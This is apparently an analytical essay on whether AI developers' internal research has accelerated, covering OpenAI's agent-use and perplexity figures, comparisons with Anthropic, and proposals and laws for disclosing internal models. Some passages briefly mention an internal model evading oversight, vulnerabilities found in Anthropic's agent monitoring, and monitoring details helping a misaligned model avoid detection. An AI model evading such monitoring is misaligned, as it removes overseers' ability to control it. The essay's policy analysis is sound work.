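Agent use at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in only five months, from May to October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) gives May as the starting point and says the figure is per calendar day, so it includes weekends. With eight-hour workdays, 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours of running time, equivalent to nearly two agents running 24 hours a day.

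In September OpenAI had used a different unit, reporting that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday, so agent time rose about 2.6 times in two months. May's 0.5 converts to 0.7, which fits OpenAI's statement that agents ran for less time in total than people worked until June.

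OpenAI also calculates what this use would cost at the prices it charges outside developers. The table combines OpenAI's figures with the September amounts in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Daily agent use at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

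These amounts would rise if staff switched to a more expensive model, even if the agents did no more work. Use is also uneven. One researcher in ten uses at least $23,000 worth a day, nearly ten times the median, so a typical researcher probably gets much less than 5.7 agent workdays. iXBT reports that by mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

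Running time measures how much researchers use agents, but not how much they gain from them. OpenAI therefore asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60% of a team with these agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, so the agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the 12 times in Anthropic's emoji polls and close to the sceptical estimates from code output. However, the question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues for reasons unrelated to output.

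### Process

OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run. They did worst at building environments for training and testing models (29%) and at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%).

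OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code tasks, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI had also noted in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If they also chose harder tasks within each length, the rates would understate the agents' improvement.

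The figures also allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. The task lengths in the next table come from fitting an S-shaped curve like METR's to OpenAI's two success rates for each month. The fit uses the midpoint of each range, on a logarithmic scale, as the task length. Each curve is based on only two points, and the task lengths for 80% success and for 25% success in October lie outside the range of the data.

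| Success rate without help | Task length in March | Task length in October |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours |

The task length at a 50% success rate doubled about 1.4 times in seven months. At the old ratio of five index points per doubling, an index rising steadily by 16.4 points a year would correspond to 1.9 doublings over the same period. The doubling in unaided success is therefore about what steady progress should produce, or slightly less, and does not require any acceleration in the underlying models.

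The table also helps to explain why Naam sees so little improvement in the same data. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google, and finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks would suggest. Naam reached 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so the exact match with the table is partly luck. But both calculations suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks they still often fail, and only slightly better at completing short ones reliably. Progress on long tasks helps researchers who can check the results quickly, but those who want to leave the work unattended need agents to become more reliable.

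People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's September report classified the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal part of it. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as the November report, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

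Staff also complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that someone has to check before a larger run. But the agents have removed at least one bottleneck. In September, OpenAI reported that fewer people were coming to several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them.

### Outputs

OpenAI's measures of research activity rose much more than its capability index. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers* reports that code per active contributor was several times its level before 2025. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record high in August. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with such figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the main bottlenecks.

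On OpenAI's own version of the ECI, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year Epoch AI finds for the whole industry since September 2024. OpenAI's version includes tests the company built, and its models score higher on it than on the original. A constant advantage would not affect the rate of improvement, but the 16.4-point figure would be too high if newer models do especially well on OpenAI's own tests.

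The difference is also small. An extra 2.4 points a year adds up to 3 points over 15 months, and two scores with standard errors of 2 points each can differ by about that much by chance. By the labour-and-compute formula used earlier, the 1.7-times uplift from the headcount question would raise the index's pace from 14 points a year to between 17 and 19. OpenAI's index is therefore roughly consistent with its researchers' estimates of how much the agents help, but also with no acceleration.

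Neither iXBT nor TechRadar specifies whether OpenAI's series includes unreleased models. The series starts at GPT-5's release, as expected if it covers only released models, but a series that includes internal models could also start there. The distinction matters because a series of only released models would miss most of any recent change.

Suppose OpenAI's internal pace had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year on 1 June 2026, and the company always released its models four months after finishing them. By 1 November, a series that included internal models would have had five months of faster progress, and its average since August 2025 would have been 18.7 points a year. A series of released models would have had only one month of faster progress and averaged 14.9. The reported average, 16.4, falls between the two. If the reported series includes internal models, it is moderately good evidence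 against a doubling that began by June. If it does not, such a doubling could have had almost no visible effect on the average.

For the same reason, the elevenfold rise in agent time is not yet evidence that the extra activity was wasted. Most of that rise happened after May. If each agent workday were worth a human workday, OpenAI's effective research labour would have grown about fivefold between May and October, and by the same formula its research pace would have at least doubled. Agent workdays are surely worth much less, given how often agents fail and need help. But even a large gain over the summer would have had little time to affect an average that starts in August 2025.

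OpenAI's security measures may have slowed its progress in the same months. In the week after it restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the number of processors assigned to training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%, but a smaller share went to the company's strongest models.

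Documented workweeks on safety and alignment also grew by 77% from January to September, and the absolute increase was the largest of any major research area at OpenAI. The company attributes this to new hires and to researchers who moved from other work, and says the growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July. Unlike the new hires, the transfers may have taken people away from capability research, so some of the productivity that agents added probably went into work that doesn't raise a capability index.

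### Perplexity and the unreleased model

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure that covers an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* graphs how well the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text after pretraining. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code.

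For each token in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. OpenAI reports the log-perplexity, which is

log-perplexity = −(average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next))

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would score 0, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69. The table converts the public values, assuming natural logarithms.

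| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.82 | 44% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as the number falls, even by amounts that look tiny, and that nobody could have predicted which ones. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

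Mowshowitz points out that the graph is almost flat for nearly three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. The decline resumes with GPT-5.3, continues steeply to GPT-6.2, and goes further with the next internal model. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is nearly twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and most of it seems to have come in 2026.

This is the best evidence so far of a recent acceleration inside OpenAI that its index does not show. It supports the view that an unreleased model is ahead of the public ones and that at least one part of the company's research has sped up. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

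The flat stretch is also the main reason not to use perplexity as a substitute for the ECI. From 2024 onwards the index rose faster than before, while OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved. Reasoning and other training after pretraining, which perplexity doesn't measure, produced nearly all of that progress. In 2026, gains from this later training may have slowed just as pretraining picked up, in which case the index could have kept its slope while perplexity fell steeply. Or the newest gains may not have reached the index yet.

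Critics have also questioned the measurements because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 100 tokens and the new one into 90. Two models that predict the whole file equally well could then have average errors per token of 0.90 and 1.00, because the same total error is divided by fewer tokens in the second case. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors would look weaker than they are relative to GPT-4, and part of the flat stretch would be an artefact. The change would not explain the decline from GPT-5.3 onwards unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

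Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the curve's whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small sample makes each value noisier, and one company's code covers only a narrow part of what a model needs to know. Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible score on this text. The curve would flatten near that limit even if each further gain mattered more.

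Mowshowitz also objects that everything about the models improved over time, so lower perplexity may not have caused the breakthrough in mathematics at 0.76. The same caution applies to Pachocki's suggestion that a similar avalanche of discoveries could come in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

### Why Anthropic's figures suggest a doubling and OpenAI's do not

METR's estimated speedup of 1.9 times compares Anthropic with its own past, while the ratio of about 1.2 (16.4 divided by 14) compares OpenAI with the industry. The table shows how much the result depends on the choice of baseline and index.

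| Recent pace | Baseline | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic since October 2025, own index | Anthropic before October 2025 | 26 against 13.6 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's public models to 1 September 2026, Epoch's index | Anthropic's public models before October 2025 | 17 against 13 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI since August 2025, own index | Industry since September 2024, Epoch's index | 16.4 against 14 | 1.2 |
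| OpenAI since August 2025, own index | Industry before April 2024, Epoch's index | 16.4 against 8 | About 2 |

The last row reflects an argument by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In Epoch's data, the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its own speed once, rather than the frontier doubling its speed twice, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale training of reasoning models, arriving a year later.

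This explains the difference between the companies better than secrecy does. OpenAI's 16.4 looks modest because the period before it already included OpenAI's speedup. This explanation also fits METR's view that causes other than AI played a large part when Anthropic's acceleration began. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. METR had seen internal data that nostalgebraist had not, though both could be right about different months.

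Unreleased models account for less of the difference. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. If OpenAI's series omits its unreleased models and adding them had a similar effect, its slope would rise from 16.4 to about 18, still far below Anthropic's 26. Some of Anthropic's internal models may not be separate generations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and scores that differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, and inferred that each internal model and its public counterpart are versions of the same pretrained model.

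dprkay also had Claude redraw METR's chart with other trend lines, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points well. On the old trend of 13.6 points, that slope would be about 22 points a year. By this reading part of Anthropic's doubling was a single large model, and the lasting difference between the companies is smaller, though dprkay judged the fit by eye and used few models.

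Anthropic may also have increased its resources faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but faster growth in staff or in processors for experiments could still explain it. OpenAI lost part of its summer to security restrictions, but a two-week delay barely affects the index.

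The perplexity data show that OpenAI's pretraining improved steeply in 2026, well after the acceleration nostalgebraist describes. This complicates the idea that each company has sped up only once. If the improvement carries over to finished models, OpenAI's index should start rising faster than 16.4 points a year with GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model that follows it.

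## Which disclosures would show a hidden acceleration

GPT-6.2 Astra may soon show whether OpenAI's recent pretraining gains raise its index, but a released model mostly reflects research from months earlier. Developers already have data that could be used to distinguish between the four explanations sooner.

| Explanation | What internal data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
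| The gains sit in unreleased models | Internal scores rise faster than public ones, and the capability gap widens | A gap that stays about the same size for a year or more |
| The gains are absorbed | Staff finish tasks much faster, work piles up waiting for processors or review, and internal scores rise only slightly faster than before | Internal scores speed up about as much as staff do, without unusual growth in compute |
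| The gains take forms that benchmarks don't score | The cost of reaching a fixed score falls faster than before, or models improve faster on new private tests than on the index | Costs fall at the old rate, and new tests show no extra progress |
| Little is hidden | Internal scores keep to the old slope, a few months ahead of public ones | Several internal models in a row well above the old trend |

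Benchmark scores can't show whether the gains from AI agents are being absorbed or were small to begin with, because the scores would be nearly the same either way. If a shortage of processors is absorbing the gains, doubling a team's compute should help far more than it would have before the team had agents, because the agents have experiments waiting to run. If the agents add little, extra compute should help about as much as it used to. Companies move processors between teams, so they may already have the records to check this.

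A controlled trial would be another way to find out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and its effects. One compares people working with AI, people working without it and AI working alone on the same research tasks. This would measure uplift without relying on people's impressions. But skilled participants are expensive, the result depends on how skilled they are, and a trial of separate tasks can't show how much of the gain reaches the next model.

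### Scores and dates for internal models

A list of internal models with their scores and dates would be the most useful single disclosure, provided it covered enough models. Suppose a developer reports its best internal and best public scores on two dates a year apart, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The change in the gap depends on four scores, so its standard error is √(4 × 2²), or 4 points, and its 95% margin is about 8. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and the lag stayed at six months, the gap would widen from 7 points to 14, and that 7-point change is within the margin. Scores for five internal models at three-month intervals would instead measure the pace with a margin of about 5 points a year, enough to distinguish 28 from 14.

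A company could make its progress look faster by testing newer models in a better harness, or slower by leaving its best model off the list. Rerunning older models in the new harness would show how much of a gain comes from the harness. Omissions are harder to catch, because only insiders know which models exist. Internal models also may not have clear versions. Kwon and Casper describe how a company can split one internal model into several variants that then develop separately. To report a score for March, the company would need a copy saved in March.

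Such scores would show rivals how far ahead a company is, which might make them hurry, but not how it got there.

The dates matter as much as the scores, because nobody can calculate a pace without them. A single date is easy to manipulate. A company could use a model internally for a month, train it for one more week and report the end of that week as the end of training, which would make the delay before release look shorter. The company could prevent this by reporting when pretraining ended, when all training ended, when most employees got access and when customers did.

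Publishing these dates before a release would warn competitors that a new model is coming. After the release, the dates would be of little use to competitors, so a developer could publish them with almost no harm to its competitive position. It would also need a deadline for publishing the dates of models it never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2, or those dates would never be published.

### Where the compute goes

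Chan and colleagues suggest that developers report how they divide their compute among pretraining, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal agents and customers. A growing share for internal agents, especially relative to the share for customers, would suggest that the company is automating its research. The compute available for experiments matters most for the absorption view.

The share of compute a company uses for experiments can mislead if the company doesn't also disclose its total compute. If that share falls from 60% to 50% while total compute triples, researchers have 2.5 times as much compute for experiments as before. Companies may also classify the same work differently, for instance when an agent runs a model as part of an experiment.

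Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive because it shows rivals a company's resources and research productivity. Many developers stopped publishing their pretraining compute in 2024. Charnock and colleagues worry that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to automate faster. They suggest disclosing normalised figures or high-level summaries instead. For example, a company could report that its compute for experiments had grown 2.5 times in a year without giving the amount.

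Another of Chan's measures is the share of research spending that goes to compute:

capital share = compute costs for research and development / total research and development costs

Compute's share of research spending should rise as AI takes over work from people. Companies already have the numbers, and disclosing them would reveal less about strategy than a full breakdown of how compute is used. But the share also rises when processors become more expensive. If compute makes up 75% of spending, a 30% increase in its price raises its share to about 80% without any automation.

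### Research output instead of activity

Compute efficiency is the closest of Chan's measures to research output. It is the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score. A developer can estimate it by comparing models it trained or ran with different amounts of compute.

Reporting efficiency gains as a percentage cut in compute makes large changes look small. If efficiency triples in a year, the compute needed for the same result falls by 67%. If progress is twice as fast, efficiency rises ninefold and the compute needed falls by 89%. Someone who saw the figure go from 67% to 89% might not realise that the pace had doubled.

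Larger training runs can also raise measured efficiency without any faster research, because some methods help more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best score a company can reach. Scoring 50% on a test may become cheaper every year while the record stays at 75%. If a developer reports both efficiency and its best score, readers can test whether gains have gone into lower costs instead of greater capability.

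None of the 14 measures counts the findings that a developer builds into its next main training run. The developer could report how many findings it adopted and how much compute they saved in total without revealing the methods to rivals. The total saving would be more informative, because the developer could inflate the count by splitting one change into several.

Most of these measures show automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI could automate most research tasks while one human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace of research. Automating that task might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measures of automation. Scores for internal models would show such a change sooner than the share of work that AI does.

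### Perplexity on a shared test

OpenAI's perplexity graph already covers an unreleased model, and the company wants other developers to publish the same measure. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the proposal on 22 November 2026. Microsoft then published its own scores, using OpenAI's test text with OpenAI's permission. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because their models share a tokenizer as well as the test text.

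For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte, which divides a model's total error by the size of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

In the earlier example, two equally good models with different tokenizers both have a total error of 90. If the file is 400 bytes long, both score 0.32 bits per byte.

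This solves the tokenizer problem but not the problem of choosing the text. A model trained mostly on code will predict code well, and a company that has the test text could train on it or on something similar. An independent organisation could keep the text secret and run the test, but it would need access to the probabilities that each internal model assigns. Developers might also accept a fixed text and report only how their own models change over time. Mowshowitz thinks this comparison matters most at first.

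A company that wants to look advanced benefits from a low perplexity score. If perplexity becomes the basis for a limit, as Pachocki proposes, a company that wants to keep training under the cap would benefit from a high score instead, and might prefer a test on which its models do badly. Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The larger problem for detecting an acceleration is still that perplexity covers only pretraining.

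### When developers should report, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for developers to answer about models they use for sensitive internal work. They cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Several would help to detect an acceleration:

- how the models score on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming
- how their capabilities differ from those of public models
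- what share of internal use goes to these models
- how long they work without human direction
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

Charnock and colleagues prioritize four questions that they think would burden developers least. Only one directly concerns the gap between internal and public capabilities, and developers would answer it with a broad description. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use but gave this lower priority. That ranking is reasonable for judging safety, but without dates, nobody can use the answers to estimate the pace of internal progress.

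Another proposal, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, April 2026), calls for a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In each report, the developer would argue that the model is safe to use. The reports could also supply the dates, though that isn't their purpose. Each could usually cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model, and indicators of insider threats would go mainly to regulators.

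These reports would show when each stronger model entered use. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, so a public summary at first use would have revealed it that much earlier. However, the developer would decide which models count as substantially more capable, and a series of small improvements might never trigger a report.

### What the law requires

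California, New York and the European Union have rules that cover internal models to some extent, but these rules mostly concern the risk of catastrophe, not the speed of progress.

California's SB 53 law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework must also cover models that only employees use, and the risk that such a model evades internal oversight. Developers must explain their safeguards before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

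They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the official digest in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a developer can set another reasonable schedule. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for public disclosures. ZwillGen, another law firm, explains that companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security. A developer could apparently meet all these duties without giving anyone a dated benchmark score.

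New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same rules on internal use. It also requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, so the state will know which companies to ask about internal models, but not which models they have.

The EU's position is less clear. Under the AI Act, a company can put a system into service for its own use, which suggests that the Act covers internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover AI that speeds up commercial model development. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice are expected to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to provide detailed reports. According to Charnock and colleagues, these reports must describe how a model has helped to develop or evaluate other models.

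That description would be very useful for detecting a hidden acceleration, but developers must provide it only when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say regulators will therefore mainly receive a high-level framework for models that stay internal. Yet they also cite a passage in the Act under which building a model into a company's own system can count as placing it on the market. On that reading, developers would have to provide the detailed report for many internal models.

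Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules. Their coverage is unclear because neither US law defines "extensive" internal use. The rules are also written for models that change in distinct steps. A company could assess a model in January, adjust it every day in February and have a much more capable one by March, with no single change large enough to report. And regulators can't independently check which internal models exist or whether the summaries they receive are accurate. SB 53 protects some employees who report problems, and they may be the only people able to reveal a model that a company has not disclosed.

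One proposed remedy is to require companies to disclose the underlying test data and methods along with the summaries. Another is to base companies' duties on how much compute they have used to run a model. This would be harder to evade than a rule that applies only when internal use is extensive, but it might not match the risk.

### Outside evaluators and public reports

An evaluator with inside access can check things that no public report would include. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its review of February and March 2026. With such access, an evaluator can run its own tests the same way on every company's models. METR did not have it for its later study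 of Anthropic's pace.

But readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement, especially when the company redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did. Public data are limited to what the company chooses to publish, but anyone can examine them. Outsiders soon questioned OpenAI's perplexity graph and reanalysed METR's chart of Anthropic's scores. Far fewer people could have criticised a confidential report.

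The two methods work better together. A developer could publish its dated scores while an evaluator checks that the list is complete and the tests are comparable. The developer and evaluator could also agree on which figures to publish before either knows the results, so the developer couldn't remove a figure just because it was embarrassing.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have reasons for secrecy beyond protecting their methods. OpenAI acknowledged that its perplexity scores give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Theft is another concern. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) says current security is probably insufficient against foreign governments. Details of how a company monitors its models could also help attackers or a misaligned model avoid detection.

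Anthropic also faces legal constraints on what it can disclose. Mowshowitz writes that the quiet period after its stock market listing lasts until 14 December 2026, and that investors might ask why a newly published figure was missing from its prospectus. He still wants the company to publish its perplexity scores, or explain why it considers them a poor measure.

Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the information can't be very commercially sensitive, because OpenAI chose to publish it. He suspects that METR's unredacted report contains similar scores for Anthropic, though he has no inside knowledge. His argument about sensitivity is persuasive for a trend that reveals no methods, especially now that Microsoft has published a score too. But a company with a large lead may lose more by revealing it than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had something to gain from publishing, because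 it was promoting perplexity as an industry standard.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold data from regulators than from the public. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and to drug companies, which submit detailed trial plans and results before they can sell a product. Those regulators have secure systems and qualified staff, which governments would still need to build for AI.

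### Publishing after a delay

Developers could share sensitive information with evaluators and regulators immediately and with everyone else later. Charnock and colleagues suggest this for details of how internal models relate to public ones. The delay makes the information less useful to rivals, but it adds another lag before the public can notice an acceleration.

Suppose a developer doubles its pace from 14 to 28 points a year on 1 January and finishes a model every three months. By the earlier calculation, outsiders need scores covering about six months of faster progress to rule out the old pace.

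| When the public gets the scores | When it could first detect the doubling |
|---|---|
| As soon as each model is finished | July |
| 90 days later | October |
| At release, after four months | November |
| At release, after six months | January |
| 180 days later, whether released or not | January |

If the release lag is four months, disclosure after a 90-day delay would inform the public only about a month earlier than the releases would. A 180-day delay would exceed that lag, so disclosure would help only with models that the developer holds back for more than 180 days or never releases. An evaluator with immediate access could detect the doubling in July, but the public would have to trust the evaluator for the next three or six months.
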